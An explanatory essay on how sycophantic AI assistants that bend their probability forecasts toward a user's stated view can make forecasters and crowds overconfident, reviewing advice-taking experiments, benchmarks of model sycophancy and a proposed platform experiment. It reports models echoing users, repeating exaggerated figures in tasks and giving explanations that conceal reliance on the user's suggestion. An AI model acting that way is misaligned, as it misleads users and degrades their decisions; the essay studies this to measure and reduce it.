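An assistant that gives everyone the same forecast harms a crowd in a different way. Suppose it has one clue of the same quality and tells all three people 60%. If they adopt its answer and drop their own evidence, the crowd has one clue instead of three. Their average of 60% is calibrated, with an expected score of 0.240. But if a platform treats the three forecasts as separate evidence and cubes the odds, it will report 77%, and the expected score will worsen to 0.269.

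Extremising overshoots in both cases, but the remedies differ. Forecasters who have each been flattered still hold separate evidence, which a platform can recover if it knows roughly how far the flattery shifted their forecasts. If they have all copied one answer from the assistant, they are no longer reporting their own evidence, so the platform should count that answer once and ask for their initial forecasts.

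*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging therefore offers little protection if the shared answer is wrong, as it was for users of Schoenegger and colleagues' biased assistant.

The assistant may have copied the shared answer from a prediction market. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment (the company that grew out of the project and sells human forecasts), cites a finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. If a hundred people had copied such a model, they would all have submitted nearly the same price as the market, and extremising their average would have wrongly treated their forecasts as independent.

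## Human advisers who agree

Psychology experiments on advice show that hearing support for an estimate can make people surer of it, even when the support contains no information. In one set of experiments, the "adviser" was a computer program that calculated its advice from the participant's own answer.

### Weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a person gives an initial estimate, sees someone else's estimate, and then gives a final one. The task is usually to estimate a quantity, such as the calories in a food. Most of these studies come from Western countries, though *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* also lists some from Chile and China. Researchers measure the influence of the advice by how far the person moved towards it:

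Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, hears 60% and ends at 45% has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the advice, so they gave it a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives it a weight of 0, and adopting it gives it a weight of 1. People typically give another person's opinion a weight of 0.2 to 0.3. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports a weight of about 0.5 for highly competent advisers.

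The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate, because the denominator is close to zero. If a forecaster starts at 70% and the adviser says 71%, a final estimate of 72% gives a weight of 2, and a final estimate of 69% gives −1. If the adviser also says 70%, the weight is undefined. People's answers often shift by a point or two when they reconsider, so with advice this close, the weight mostly reflects those shifts.

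Researchers usually count weights above 1 as 1 and negative weights as 0, which creates another error. Suppose someone starts at 70% and ignores advice of 71%, but her estimate drifts to 72% half the time and to 68% the other half. Her weights of 2 and −2 are counted as 1 and 0, which average 0.5, as if she had moved halfway towards the advice.

This practice could also hide an agreeable assistant's effect on probability forecasts. If a forecaster at 70% hears 72% from the assistant, feels encouraged and moves to 80%, she has moved 10 points when the advice was only 2 points away. Her weight of 5 is recorded as 1, the same as if she had adopted the advice and stopped at 72%. Reporting the change in percentage points would avoid this.

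### Support that contained no information

In the first of six experiments by Schultze and colleagues, 27 students estimated 60 distances between European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A program generated advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by between 5% and 75%, but the students believed the advice came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier study. Advice close to a student's estimate was therefore not evidence that the estimate was right.

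When the advice was closest to their initial estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time. The advice had almost no influence as measured by weight of advice, which is how far people move their estimate toward the advice, but students' confidence rose most in these cases. The increase in confidence shrank as the advice got further from their estimate, and was not detectable once the two differed by more than about 35% to 40%.

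Later experiments with calories and historical dates found a similar pattern. In the last experiment, with 98 students, the fitted curve implies that confidence rose by about 0.8 points when the advice was 5% away from the student's own estimate, 0.2 points when it was 50% away and hardly at all when it was 150% away.

The students' reaction was reasonable, because they thought another person had reached nearly the same answer independently. The experiments don't show that people gain too much confidence from real agreement, and Schultze and colleagues say testing this would require real advice.

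*Spurious consensus and opinion revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) did use real opinions. As Schultze and colleagues describe the design, each participant saw estimates from three earlier participants, chosen either at random or because they were close to the participant's own estimate. People who saw the similar estimates were much more likely to keep their initial answer, and they were more confident in their final judgements even though those judgements were less accurate.

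In an invented example, a food contains 200 calories and a participant guesses 300. Three random people guess 150, 220 and 260, so the average of all four guesses is about 233. Three people chosen for their similarity to the participant guess 280, 290 and 310, which makes the average 295. The second group looks more convincing because its members agree, but including their guesses leaves the average almost three times as far from the truth.

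All six advisers answered honestly. The selection caused the harm, as it does when an assistant reports only the true facts that suit its user.

### Discussion and extra information

People can also become overconfident without an agreeable adviser. In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995), people discussed a decision with others before making it alone. In two studies of sports predictions, discussion raised confidence but didn't improve accuracy, calibration or resolution. On dilemmas about taking risks, people often kept their choice and didn't become less confident, even when all their discussion partners disagreed with them.

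Heath and Gonzalez suggest that discussion raises confidence because people have to explain their choices. In a third study, which they call preliminary, people became more confident after building a case for their position on their own. Explaining a forecast to a chatbot might therefore make a forecaster more confident whatever the chatbot replies. To separate this effect from that of sycophancy, a trial would need a group that writes out its reasons without receiving a reply.

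The Good Judgment teams, which had instructions to challenge each other, gained more in accuracy than in confidence.

Reading more can have a similar effect. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) found in three studies that extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of these studies in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). College football experts predicted the winners of games from team statistics, without knowing the teams' names. They started with six statistics per team and received six more at a time, up to 30.

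| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 6 statistics | 68% | 63% | 5 points |
| With 30 statistics | 79% | 67% | 12 points |

If everyone had given the average confidence for every game, the Brier score would have been 0.236 in both cases, because the greater overconfidence would have cancelled out the benefit of picking more winners. If confidence had risen by only four points, in line with accuracy, the score would have improved to 0.224.

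Nobody had selected these statistics to please the experts. Markman suggests that more information gives people more freedom to pick whatever supports their existing view. So even a long, balanced answer from an assistant could leave a forecaster overconfident.

Some extra information makes predictions worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports that basketball fans predicted games more confidently but less accurately when they knew the teams' names. When they bet real money, they earned less if they knew the names, but still believed the names helped.

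Overconfidence can also make people less willing to accept later corrections. *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which people who made estimates in pairs were more confident than people working alone and gave less weight to outside estimates. The pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had given those estimates more weight. Similarly, a forecaster whose assistant has just supported her forecast of 85% might dismiss a crowd forecast of 60% that she would otherwise have taken seriously.

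### Why advisers become yes men

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed how a firm's attempt to motivate its staff can lead them to tell managers what the managers already believe. In the model, the firm needs to encourage effort but relies on a supervisor's subjective evaluation of the work.

A manager might look into the same question as her analyst and reward him if their conclusions match. This can encourage effort because both conclusions depend partly on the truth, so careful work is more likely to produce a match than a guess.

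If the analyst has no idea what the manager thinks, his honest estimate is also his best guess at her conclusion. But once he learns something about her opinion, he can improve his chance of a reward by moving his report towards it.

Suppose an analyst's research suggests a 60% chance that a product will succeed, but he hears that his manager believes 80%, so he reports 70%. An analyst who found 65% and moved a third of the way towards 80% would also report 70%, as would an honest analyst who found 70%. The manager can't tell these cases apart, so she loses information about what the research found. If the analyst reports 80%, his research has no influence on the report, and his apparent agreement may make her more confident even though he privately disagrees.

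Prendergast finds that a firm may do better without performance pay, because its workers then report honestly. Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that well-designed contracts can secure both effort and honesty. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, so a firm can also reward honesty by paying advisers according to their Brier scores.

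Advisers can also slant their recommendations when nobody rewards them for agreeing. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, model an adviser who wants a decision-maker to choose one of several projects rather than reject them all. The adviser may recommend the project that looks better to the decision-maker, even when another project would be better for both of them.

### When agreement is good evidence

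An adviser's agreement is good evidence that a forecaster is right if he formed his view independently and would have told her if he disagreed. Suppose the forecaster and her adviser are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the chance that she is right rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%.

The next table shows what happens if the adviser sometimes agrees automatically and otherwise gives his own view.

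| How often he agrees automatically | Chance she is right if he agrees | Chance she is right if he disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 84% | 50% |
| Half the time | 75% | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 71% | 50% |
| Always | 70% | He never disagrees |

The more often an adviser agrees automatically, the less informative his agreement is. His disagreement stays just as informative, because he disagrees only when he gives his own view. A forecaster who suspects her AI assistant of flattery should therefore discount its agreement but not its objections.

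Even advisers who have never spoken to each other can make the same mistake. Schultze and colleagues note that agreement justifies more confidence only if the two estimates are independent and neither person is strongly biased. In *Two to Tango*, Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) found that working together generally made pairs more accurate at estimating quantities. But it didn't help long-term dance partners estimate their own performance scores, because both partners tended to overestimate them.

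Confidence doesn't reliably reveal these shared mistakes. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people without letting them talk and took the more confident person's answer to each question. This usually improved accuracy. But confidence depended on how widely people shared a view rather than on whether it was correct, so the more confident answer was misleading on questions that most people got wrong.

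### What carries over to AI advisers

Like a sycophantic assistant, the program that Schultze and colleagues used based its answers on the user's. But the students thought their adviser had answered first, without knowing their estimates. Someone who has just told a chatbot her forecast has a reason to doubt that its agreement is independent. The increase in confidence could therefore be smaller with a chatbot, if users think about this. The experiments on political discussions suggest that many don't, because people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

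Users may also overestimate how independent different chatbots are. Three assistants that support the same forecast may seem like three separate advisers even if they were trained on similar text. Asking the same assistant again in a new conversation gives even less independent confirmation.

In a later experiment by Schultze and colleagues, advice raised students' confidence more when they thought the adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 rather than 78th. A chatbot's agreement may have an unusually large effect if users treat its polished writing as a sign of competence. A human adviser might hesitate or admit to not having followed the news, which would give the person asking a reason for doubt.

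The students saw only a number, whereas a chatbot usually also gives reasons. Schultze and colleagues point out that a good explanation might persuade people to accept advice far from their own view. A chatbot that disagrees could therefore influence users more than a bare number would, but one that agrees can also give them new arguments for their own forecast.

Even an assistant that isn't sycophantic can reinforce a mistaken forecast, because it is always available and a user can keep asking until it agrees. A colleague would probably object to hearing the same question five times. If each new conversation had an independent 30% chance of supporting the forecast, a user willing to try three times would have a 66% chance of getting support. Answers from the same model aren't fully independent, so the increase would usually be smaller.

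Prendergast's model partly applies to AI assistants. Training on human approval, like pay in the model, rewards answers for matching what the evaluator believes, though assistants don't need pay to make them work hard. Users often make matching easy by stating their opinion in the question.

Minson and colleagues found that people moved their estimates further toward a partner's, and became more accurate, when they asked about the partner's reasons than when they explained their own. This suggests that a forecaster could use an assistant better by asking it to explain its forecast rather than defending her own.

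In three studies, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who couldn't form their own estimate before using other people's opinions were more accurate but less confident than those who could. Forecasters who consult an assistant before forming a view might also be more accurate if its forecasts are good, and the assistant would have no opinion of theirs to agree with. However, they would have no initial forecast of their own, and their final forecasts might add little independent information to a crowd's average.

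## How far assistants bend their own forecasts towards the user

A chatbot can answer the same question twice, once knowing the user's opinion and once in a new conversation without knowing it. The difference between the two answers shows how far it bends towards the user. In ordinary conversation, the most agreeable of the leading models of August 2026 moved more than a quarter as far as the user's opinion did, and the least agreeable hardly moved. All of them moved further when users gave them a task instead of asking a question.

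Those tests used general claims, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement for current models forecasting real events. This gap matters more than it did two years ago because the best AI forecasts are now about as accurate as those of human experts, so users lose more when an assistant abandons its own forecast.

### Asking three times

Suppose a forecaster thinks a bill has an 80% chance of passing. Asked without any mention of her view, an assistant says 60%, which is its blind forecast. In a second conversation it hears that she thinks 80%, and it says 75%. The echo coefficient is the share of the gap that has closed:

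Echo coefficient = (advice − blind forecast) / (initial forecast − blind forecast) = (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75

An assistant that ignores the user's forecast has a coefficient of 0, and one that adopts it has a coefficient of 1. This coefficient is the weight of advice with the roles reversed, and is just as unstable when the two forecasts start close together. A tester should therefore choose initial user forecasts well away from the assistant's blind forecast, and ask each version of the question many times.

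Some of the 0.75 may be sensible weight given to the forecaster's opinion rather than sycophancy, since she may know something the assistant doesn't. To separate the two, the tester attributes the same 80% to someone else in a third conversation. If the assistant now says 66%, it closes 0.3 of the gap in response to another person's opinion, and the other 0.45 comes from the opinion being the user's own.

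The third conversation is an imperfect control because an assistant might infer that a user who mentions only one person's opinion shares it, or might have reason to think the user is better informed than the stranger. An assistant could also give too much weight to anyone's unexplained opinion, which would be a fault but not sycophancy.

### The user's opinion or somebody else's

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, made this three-way comparison with six small or inexpensive models. The models estimated one of three probabilities: that an unfinished conversation would end in a particular way, such as a deal or a personal attack; that an action was moral; or that a culture would accept some behaviour. Each question included a piece of evidence. In one version nobody gave an opinion, in another a named person believed the outcome would happen, and in the third the user did.

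The researchers measured the change in log-odds. The table shows how far each model's average change would move a blind forecast of 60%.

| Model | After another person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 59% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 69% |
| Phi-4 | 64% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62% | 64% |

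The user's opinion moved every model significantly further than another person's did. But GPT-4o-mini moved about four-fifths as far when the opinion was another person's, and a test without that comparison would have counted all of its movement as sycophancy. The two Llama models barely moved unless the opinion was the user's.

The second and third versions differ only in whose opinion it is, so comparing them isolates the effect of that difference. The comparison with the blind version is harder to interpret because, in the main test, the blind question presented the evidence as a known fact, while the other two presented it as somebody's reason for a belief. A model might give the evidence less weight in that form, which could hide some of the effect of including an opinion.

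Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the movement made the models less consistent. They used each model's other answers to calculate the probability it should have given under Bayes' rule. For example, if a model thinks a deal is 50% likely, and that the evidence is twice as likely if there will be a deal as if there won't, it should answer 67%. If sycophancy moves it from 60% to 65%, it happens to end up closer to that answer, but a move from 75% to 80% takes it further away. In the study, errors generally grew where a model had already overreacted to the evidence and shrank where it had underreacted. The test doesn't measure accuracy, since a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong.

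Training the smallest model to give consistent answers cut the extra effect of the user's opinion, compared with a stranger's, by about 90% with one method and 65% with another. But other people's opinions, which previously had no effect, then began to shift the model's answers too. After training with the first method, the user's opinion still shifted the answers over half as far as before, and a stranger's opinion shifted them nearly as far as the user's. A forecaster would still have received much of her own opinion back.

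These tests expressed opinions in words, without a number, so we can't calculate an echo coefficient from the results because there is no numerical gap to divide by.

### Sycophancy in ordinary language

Most users don't ask for a probability, but an assistant can still move towards their view by softening its wording. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured this for 18 models, using 349 claims about subjects such as health, history and politics. Two language models wrote about 32 messages on each claim, as sceptical users, neutral users and believers. The same two models then judged what probability each message and each reply expressed. The researchers dropped messages that contained new evidence, because a model should respond to evidence.

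The Pander Score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means the reply moves a fifth as far as the user's opinion does. This is close to an echo coefficient of 0.2. If an assistant always closes a fifth of the gap between its own view and the user's, its slope is also 0.2, so the slope gives the coefficient without a blind question.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
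|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

If GLM-5.2 assigns a claim a 50% probability, its replies in conversation would express about 40% to a user whose message implies 20%, and about 60% to a user whose message implies 80%. If the users gave it a task instead, the replies would express about 27% and 73%.

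The second column may matter more to forecasters. "I'm at 80%, write up the case for my forecast" is a task rather than a question, and it resembles what the checkers in Ming's pilot asked for. Botas and colleagues excluded tasks where the user wants one-sided arguments, such as preparing for a debate. They kept those where a false assumption would matter, such as a doctor who states that a patient is at no serious risk and wants a report supporting discharge. A model can do the task and still correct the assumption. When asked to write a health notice containing an exaggerated figure, Claude Fable 5 corrected the figure in the notice, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

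The ranking of models is more reliable than the scores. Changing the judges did not reverse any statistically significant difference between models. But two models wrote the messages used in the test, and every tested model's conversation score was 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's messages than on the other's. Claude Fable 5's score of about zero therefore probably combines a positive score on one set with a negative score on the other. A low score also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a model that never changed its forecasts, even when given strong evidence, would score zero.

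The test covers only a model's first reply, as does Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models. It is only in English, and few of its claims resemble the questions on a forecasting site, where the answer is unknown and the user's guess is harder to dismiss.

### Uncertain outcomes and hesitant users

There is some evidence that models give way to users more readily when the answer is uncertain. Sicilia and colleagues had four models read part of a conversation and predict how it would end, with and without a user's suggestion. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost or gained.

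| Model | After a wrong suggestion | After a right suggestion | How often users must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −45 | +31 | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | −39 | +42 | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −38 | +29 | 57% |
| Qwen2 72B | −21 | +18 | 54% |

Llama was 77 percentage points more accurate when the user suggested the right answer than when the user suggested a wrong one, so its answer must have depended on the suggestion for at least 77% of the questions. For Qwen2, the largest dense model of the four, the figure was at least 39%.

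The last column, the break-even point, is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. If a model copies the user on some questions and ignores her on the rest, this point equals the model's own accuracy without suggestions, so her suggestions help only if she is right more often than the model would have been. These models were barely better than a coin toss, so users didn't need to be very accurate to help. If a model were right 80% of the time, most people's suggestions would make it less accurate.

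On factual questions, the gap for Llama and Mixtral was about 37 points, roughly half the gap on conversations. Sicilia and colleagues suspect that the models are more sycophantic about conversations because future events are uncertain. The question format could also explain the difference. The factual questions had up to ten possible answers and the wrong suggestions were random, so many were probably easy to reject. The conversations had only two possible outcomes, deal or no deal, and both usually seem possible.

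The user's stated confidence made surprisingly little difference to how much accuracy the models lost. Qwen2 lost 20 points when users said they were about 80% sure of a wrong suggestion, and 17 when they said they were about 20% sure. Between the same two levels, Mixtral's loss fell by only one point and Mistral's didn't fall at all. Someone who is only 20% sure that there will be a deal thinks there probably won't be one, so a model that interpreted the number correctly would have moved away from the suggestion.

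The model's explanations wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Only 1.5% of Qwen2's explanations mentioned that the answer depended on the user's suggestion, and human readers did not find explanations written after wrong suggestions significantly less convincing.

The four models are now very old, and the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so these effect sizes probably don't apply to current assistants, though the break-even calculation still does.

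### Measurements expire

An assistant can become much more sycophantic without changing its name, as GPT-4o did with the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. An echo coefficient measured in March would have been a poor guide to the version people used in April.

Developers can also reduce sycophancy through training. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer each true-or-false question many times and predict how often its other attempts would give each answer. They rewarded accurate predictions and answers that turned out to be more common than predicted. The share of answers that flipped under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method doesn't require known answers, so it could suit forecasting. But the test used factual questions, and the method could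 reward a confidently wrong model for repeating its answer.

A simpler remedy is for users to rephrase their assertions as neutral questions. Mytsyk and colleagues cite research by Dubois and colleagues (2026), who found that this worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

### How good the blind forecast has become

In summer 2026, Metaculus's professionals beat the best AI forecasters by 0.26 points, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), according to Wilson. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking, but AI systems took four of the top ten, up from one in the spring. A team of all 274 AI entrants finished 12 points behind the professionals, so someone who opens an ordinary chatbot may get a much worse forecast than the best systems' results suggest.

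The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July 2026. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that mixes questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction platforms. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions, which often concern one-off events where looking up data isn't enough.

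Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human side of this comparison dates from July 2024. The institute has to extrapolate from those forecasts and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally a large part of their work. In the Good Judgment tournaments, people forecast considerably better in teams, which supports this objection. Good Judgment also considers some of the platform questions too easy to answer from databases, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

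Its other objection is that AI systems may be repeating market prices. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and referred to market-based trackers to explain some of its forecasts. This gives good reason to doubt that such a system has judgement of its own. But the objection matters less to a user who hasn't looked at the market, because a copied market price is still a better forecast than most people's guesses. An assistant that moves from that price towards her guess will usually make its forecast less accurate.

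Good Judgment also noted that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly competition. The margin is no longer large. It was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and smaller in summer. Some sceptics have also changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that AI forecasters are now close to human performance, a year after arguing that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

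All these systems forecast without first hearing a user's opinion, and an assistant that hears one may do worse.

### What an echo costs

Suppose a user's forecasts are typically 20 percentage points away from the true chances. If her errors and the assistant's are independent and average out to zero, then advice with an echo coefficient of e adds this much to the Brier score, compared with knowing the true chances:

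(1 − e)² × a + e² × u

Here a is the mean squared error of the assistant's blind forecasts against the true chances, and u is the same error for the user's initial forecasts, 0.2² = 0.04. The formula gives the lowest score when e = a / (a + u).

| Typical error of the blind forecast | Added to score by blind forecast | Added by advice with an echo of 0.5 | Best echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0.50 |
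| 10 points | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.20 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.0106 | 0.06 |

When the assistant is no better than the user, moving its forecast halfway to the user's halves the penalty, because this averages two independent opinions. But the same move quadruples the penalty when the assistant's typical error is only five points. If their errors overlap because both have read the same news, the better forecaster should move even less.

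The advice in every row is still better than the user's own forecast, which adds 0.04, so the loss appears only when the advice is compared with the blind forecast.

The loss is larger if she averages the advice with her initial forecast, as people often do with numbers. With the best assistant in the table, her penalty would be 0.0106 if she averaged in the blind forecast, but it is 0.0227 if she averages in the echoed advice, because three-quarters of the result is then her own opinion.

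The formula also shows when an assistant should defer to the user. If the user works for a legislator and her forecasts about bills are typically within 5 points, while the assistant's are within 10, the best echo is 0.8. The assistant can't tell from her 80% alone whether she has inside knowledge or a hunch, so it would have to ask for her reasons before deciding how far to move.

If the Pander Scores carried over to forecasting, the damage would depend heavily on the model and the request. For an assistant with a typical error of 5 points, an echo of 0.07, like GPT-5.6 Sol's in conversation, would not raise the penalty. An echo of 0.7, like GLM-5.2's when given a task, would raise it about eightfold, from 0.0025 for a forecast made without knowing the user's view to about 0.020.

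## How a forecasting platform could detect the effect

Forecasting sites already have real questions, practised forecasters and a record of outcomes, which most experiments on assistants lacked. But they don't seem to record a forecaster's estimate before she consults an assistant, or the assistant's reply. A platform that recorded both, and randomly varied whether the assistant was given the forecaster's estimate, could detect within weeks whether the assistant was shifting its answers toward that estimate. Finding out whether this made people's forecasts worse would take longer, because hundreds of questions would have to resolve first.

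### What platforms allow and record now

Under rules dated June 2025, people in Metaculus competitions may use AI "as long as the final submissions reflect their own decisions and understanding". Bots can't win prizes unless a competition makes an exception. The rules don't require people to disclose their use of AI, and Metaculus's early 2025 community guidelines ban plagiarism without mentioning AI. A forecaster who copies a chatbot's number without thinking arguably breaks the competition rule, but one whose chatbot encouraged her to go from 70% to 85% doesn't, because she made the decision herself.

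Metaculus also runs tournaments for bots, and their rules come close to requiring a blind forecast. In 2024, Metaculus barred bot owners from letting their own forecast on a question influence the bot's. The 2026 rules still forbid human involvement and require each bot to post its reasoning with its forecast. However, the 2024 rules let bots use any public forecast, including those on Metaculus, so a bot could partly repeat the opinion of a crowd that its owner belongs to.

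The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting programme that has since closed, asked for more disclosure. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in September 2024, told people to use AI for research and to name the model behind any AI-generated content. Administrators could remove rationales that seemed to come straight from a chatbot. These rules would have caught copied text, but not a forecaster who changed her probability after talking to a chatbot and then explained the change in her own words.

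The programme also published advice on using ChatGPT and Claude. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's worked example, a forecaster tells Claude why they see an 11% chance that Vladimir Putin will cease to be Russia's president by March 2023, and asks for gaps in the argument. Claude lists six. One of them, that Putin could lose an election, is weak because no election was due in that period.

Asking for gaps is a sensible way to avoid one-sided support. But Claude saw the 11% first and gave no probability of its own, so there was no blind forecast to compare with the user's. The article also recommends using AI for research before making a first forecast. If forecasters do this, an assistant has already influenced them by the time the platform records their first number, so that number can't serve as a forecast made without AI.

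Good Judgment, which runs the public site Good Judgment Open, argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). This leaves open whether people should give the AI their own forecast first.

Prediction markets record trades rather than beliefs. Someone who pays 60 cents for a bet on yes presumably thinks the chance is above 60%, but the trade doesn't show whether she thinks it is 65% or 95%. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that six language models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, a regulated American market, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. Profits depend on the timing and size of bets as well as the quality of forecasts, so they are a poor measure of accuracy or calibration. If an assistant made a trader overconfident, she might bet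 more, but the market would have no record of her probability to check.

### Why observing users isn't enough

A platform could ask its members whether they use AI and compare the scores of users and non-users. This comparison could mislead because people choose whether and how to use an assistant, as they did in Ming's pilot. If weaker forecasters are more likely to use AI, its users may have worse scores even if it helps them.

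Tracking the whole platform's calibration wouldn't solve this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. If a platform began asking more questions about those subjects as AI use grew, its calibration would get worse even if chatbots had no effect. Collective forecasts can also stay well calibrated while individual forecasters become overconfident in opposite directions.

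Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* lists the requirements for a fair contest between people and AI: the same questions, timing, rules and information. A comparison of assistants needs the same conditions, which a platform can provide by randomly assigning forecasters to assistants within each question, so that the groups differ only in the assistant they get.

### A design in six steps

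No platform seems to have run the following experiment, though most of it would need only small changes to an ordinary forecasting page.

1. The forecaster reads the question and enters her initial forecast. The platform locks it before it opens any chat window.
2. The platform asks the assistant the same question several times, in new sessions that contain nothing about the forecaster, and averages the answers. This is the blind forecast.
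3. The platform randomly assigns her, for this question only, to an assistant that sees her number, the same assistant without her number, or no assistant.
4. The platform records the probability that the assistant gives her, which is its advice.
5. She enters her final forecast before she sees anyone else's.
6. The platform adds the outcome once the question resolves.

The platform can use one set of blind answers for everyone who forecasts on the same question that day. This saves money if it uses a specialised forecasting system, since Astral Codex Ten found these slower and more expensive than an ordinary chatbot. The platform should collect the blind answers on the same day as the advice, because otherwise new information could explain any difference between the two.

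The two assistants should have identical instructions except for the line containing the forecaster's number. The assistant without that line should give its probability before she can type anything, because her first message might reveal her view. If she can chat afterwards, the assistant may still start agreeing with her. A stricter version would give both groups a written answer and no chat, which would isolate the effect of the assistant seeing the number but be less like normal use.

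People without an assistant should spend the same few minutes reconsidering and write down their reasons, since explaining a forecast may itself raise confidence. The platform can also ask the assistant about each question again, attributing the user's number to another forecaster, without showing anyone the answer. Atwell and colleagues used this comparison to separate sycophancy from ordinary respect for an opinion.

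An outside researcher might want proof that nobody changed the initial forecasts later. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's contest for AI forecasters, each entrant first publishes a code calculated from its forecasts and a secret number, then reveals the forecasts and the number after the deadline. Anyone can then recalculate the code, which won't match if the entrant has changed a forecast. For most studies, a locked, timestamped entry would probably be enough.

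The table shows invented records for three people who start with the same forecast on the same question.

| Assigned to | Initial forecast | Blind forecast | Advice | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that sees her number | 80% | 60% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant that doesn't see it | 80% | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| No assistant | 80% | 60% | – | 79% |

Over many questions, comparing the first two groups shows the effect of agreeableness, and comparing the first and third shows whether the assistant helps at all.

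### Tests that don't need outcomes

Once it has enough conversations, the platform can estimate the echo coefficient, which measures how far the advice moves from the blind forecast towards the user's, as a fraction of the gap between them. Averaging the coefficients from individual conversations would work badly, because they become erratic when the user starts close to the blind forecast. Suppose the blind forecast is 60%, three users start at 80%, 50% and 62%, and the assistant tells them 65%, 58% and 63%. Their coefficients are 0.25, 0.2 and 1.5.

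| Initial forecast minus blind forecast | Advice minus blind forecast | Echo coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | +5 | 0.25 |
| −10 | −2 | 0.20 |
| +2 | +3 | 1.50 |

The average coefficient is 0.65, mostly because of the third user, whose advice differed from the blind forecast by only two points. A better estimate is the slope of the line through the origin that best fits the second column against the first. This slope is the sum of the products of each user's two differences, divided by the sum of the squares in the first column, which gives (100 + 20 + 6) / (400 + 100 + 4) = 0.25.

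This slope can still make an independent assistant look sycophantic, because the blind forecast is part of both differences. If one blind answer is unusually low, the user's forecast and the advice will both appear to be above it. Suppose the assistant's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and users' initial forecasts differ from its typical answer with a standard deviation of 15. With a single blind answer, an assistant that ignores its users would appear to have an echo of 25 / (225 + 25) = 0.1. Averaging ten blind answers reduces this to about 0.01. The platform can also measure how much echo the method itself produces by calculating the slope for the group whose assistant never saw their initial forecasts.

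The second test measures how far people move away from 50% in the direction they already favoured. Going from 70% to 78% counts as +8, and so does going from 30% to 22%. Going from 80% to 74% counts as −6. The test excludes people who start at exactly 50%, because they favour neither direction. People with extreme initial forecasts often move back towards the middle when they reconsider, so the average movement means little unless the platform compares it between groups.

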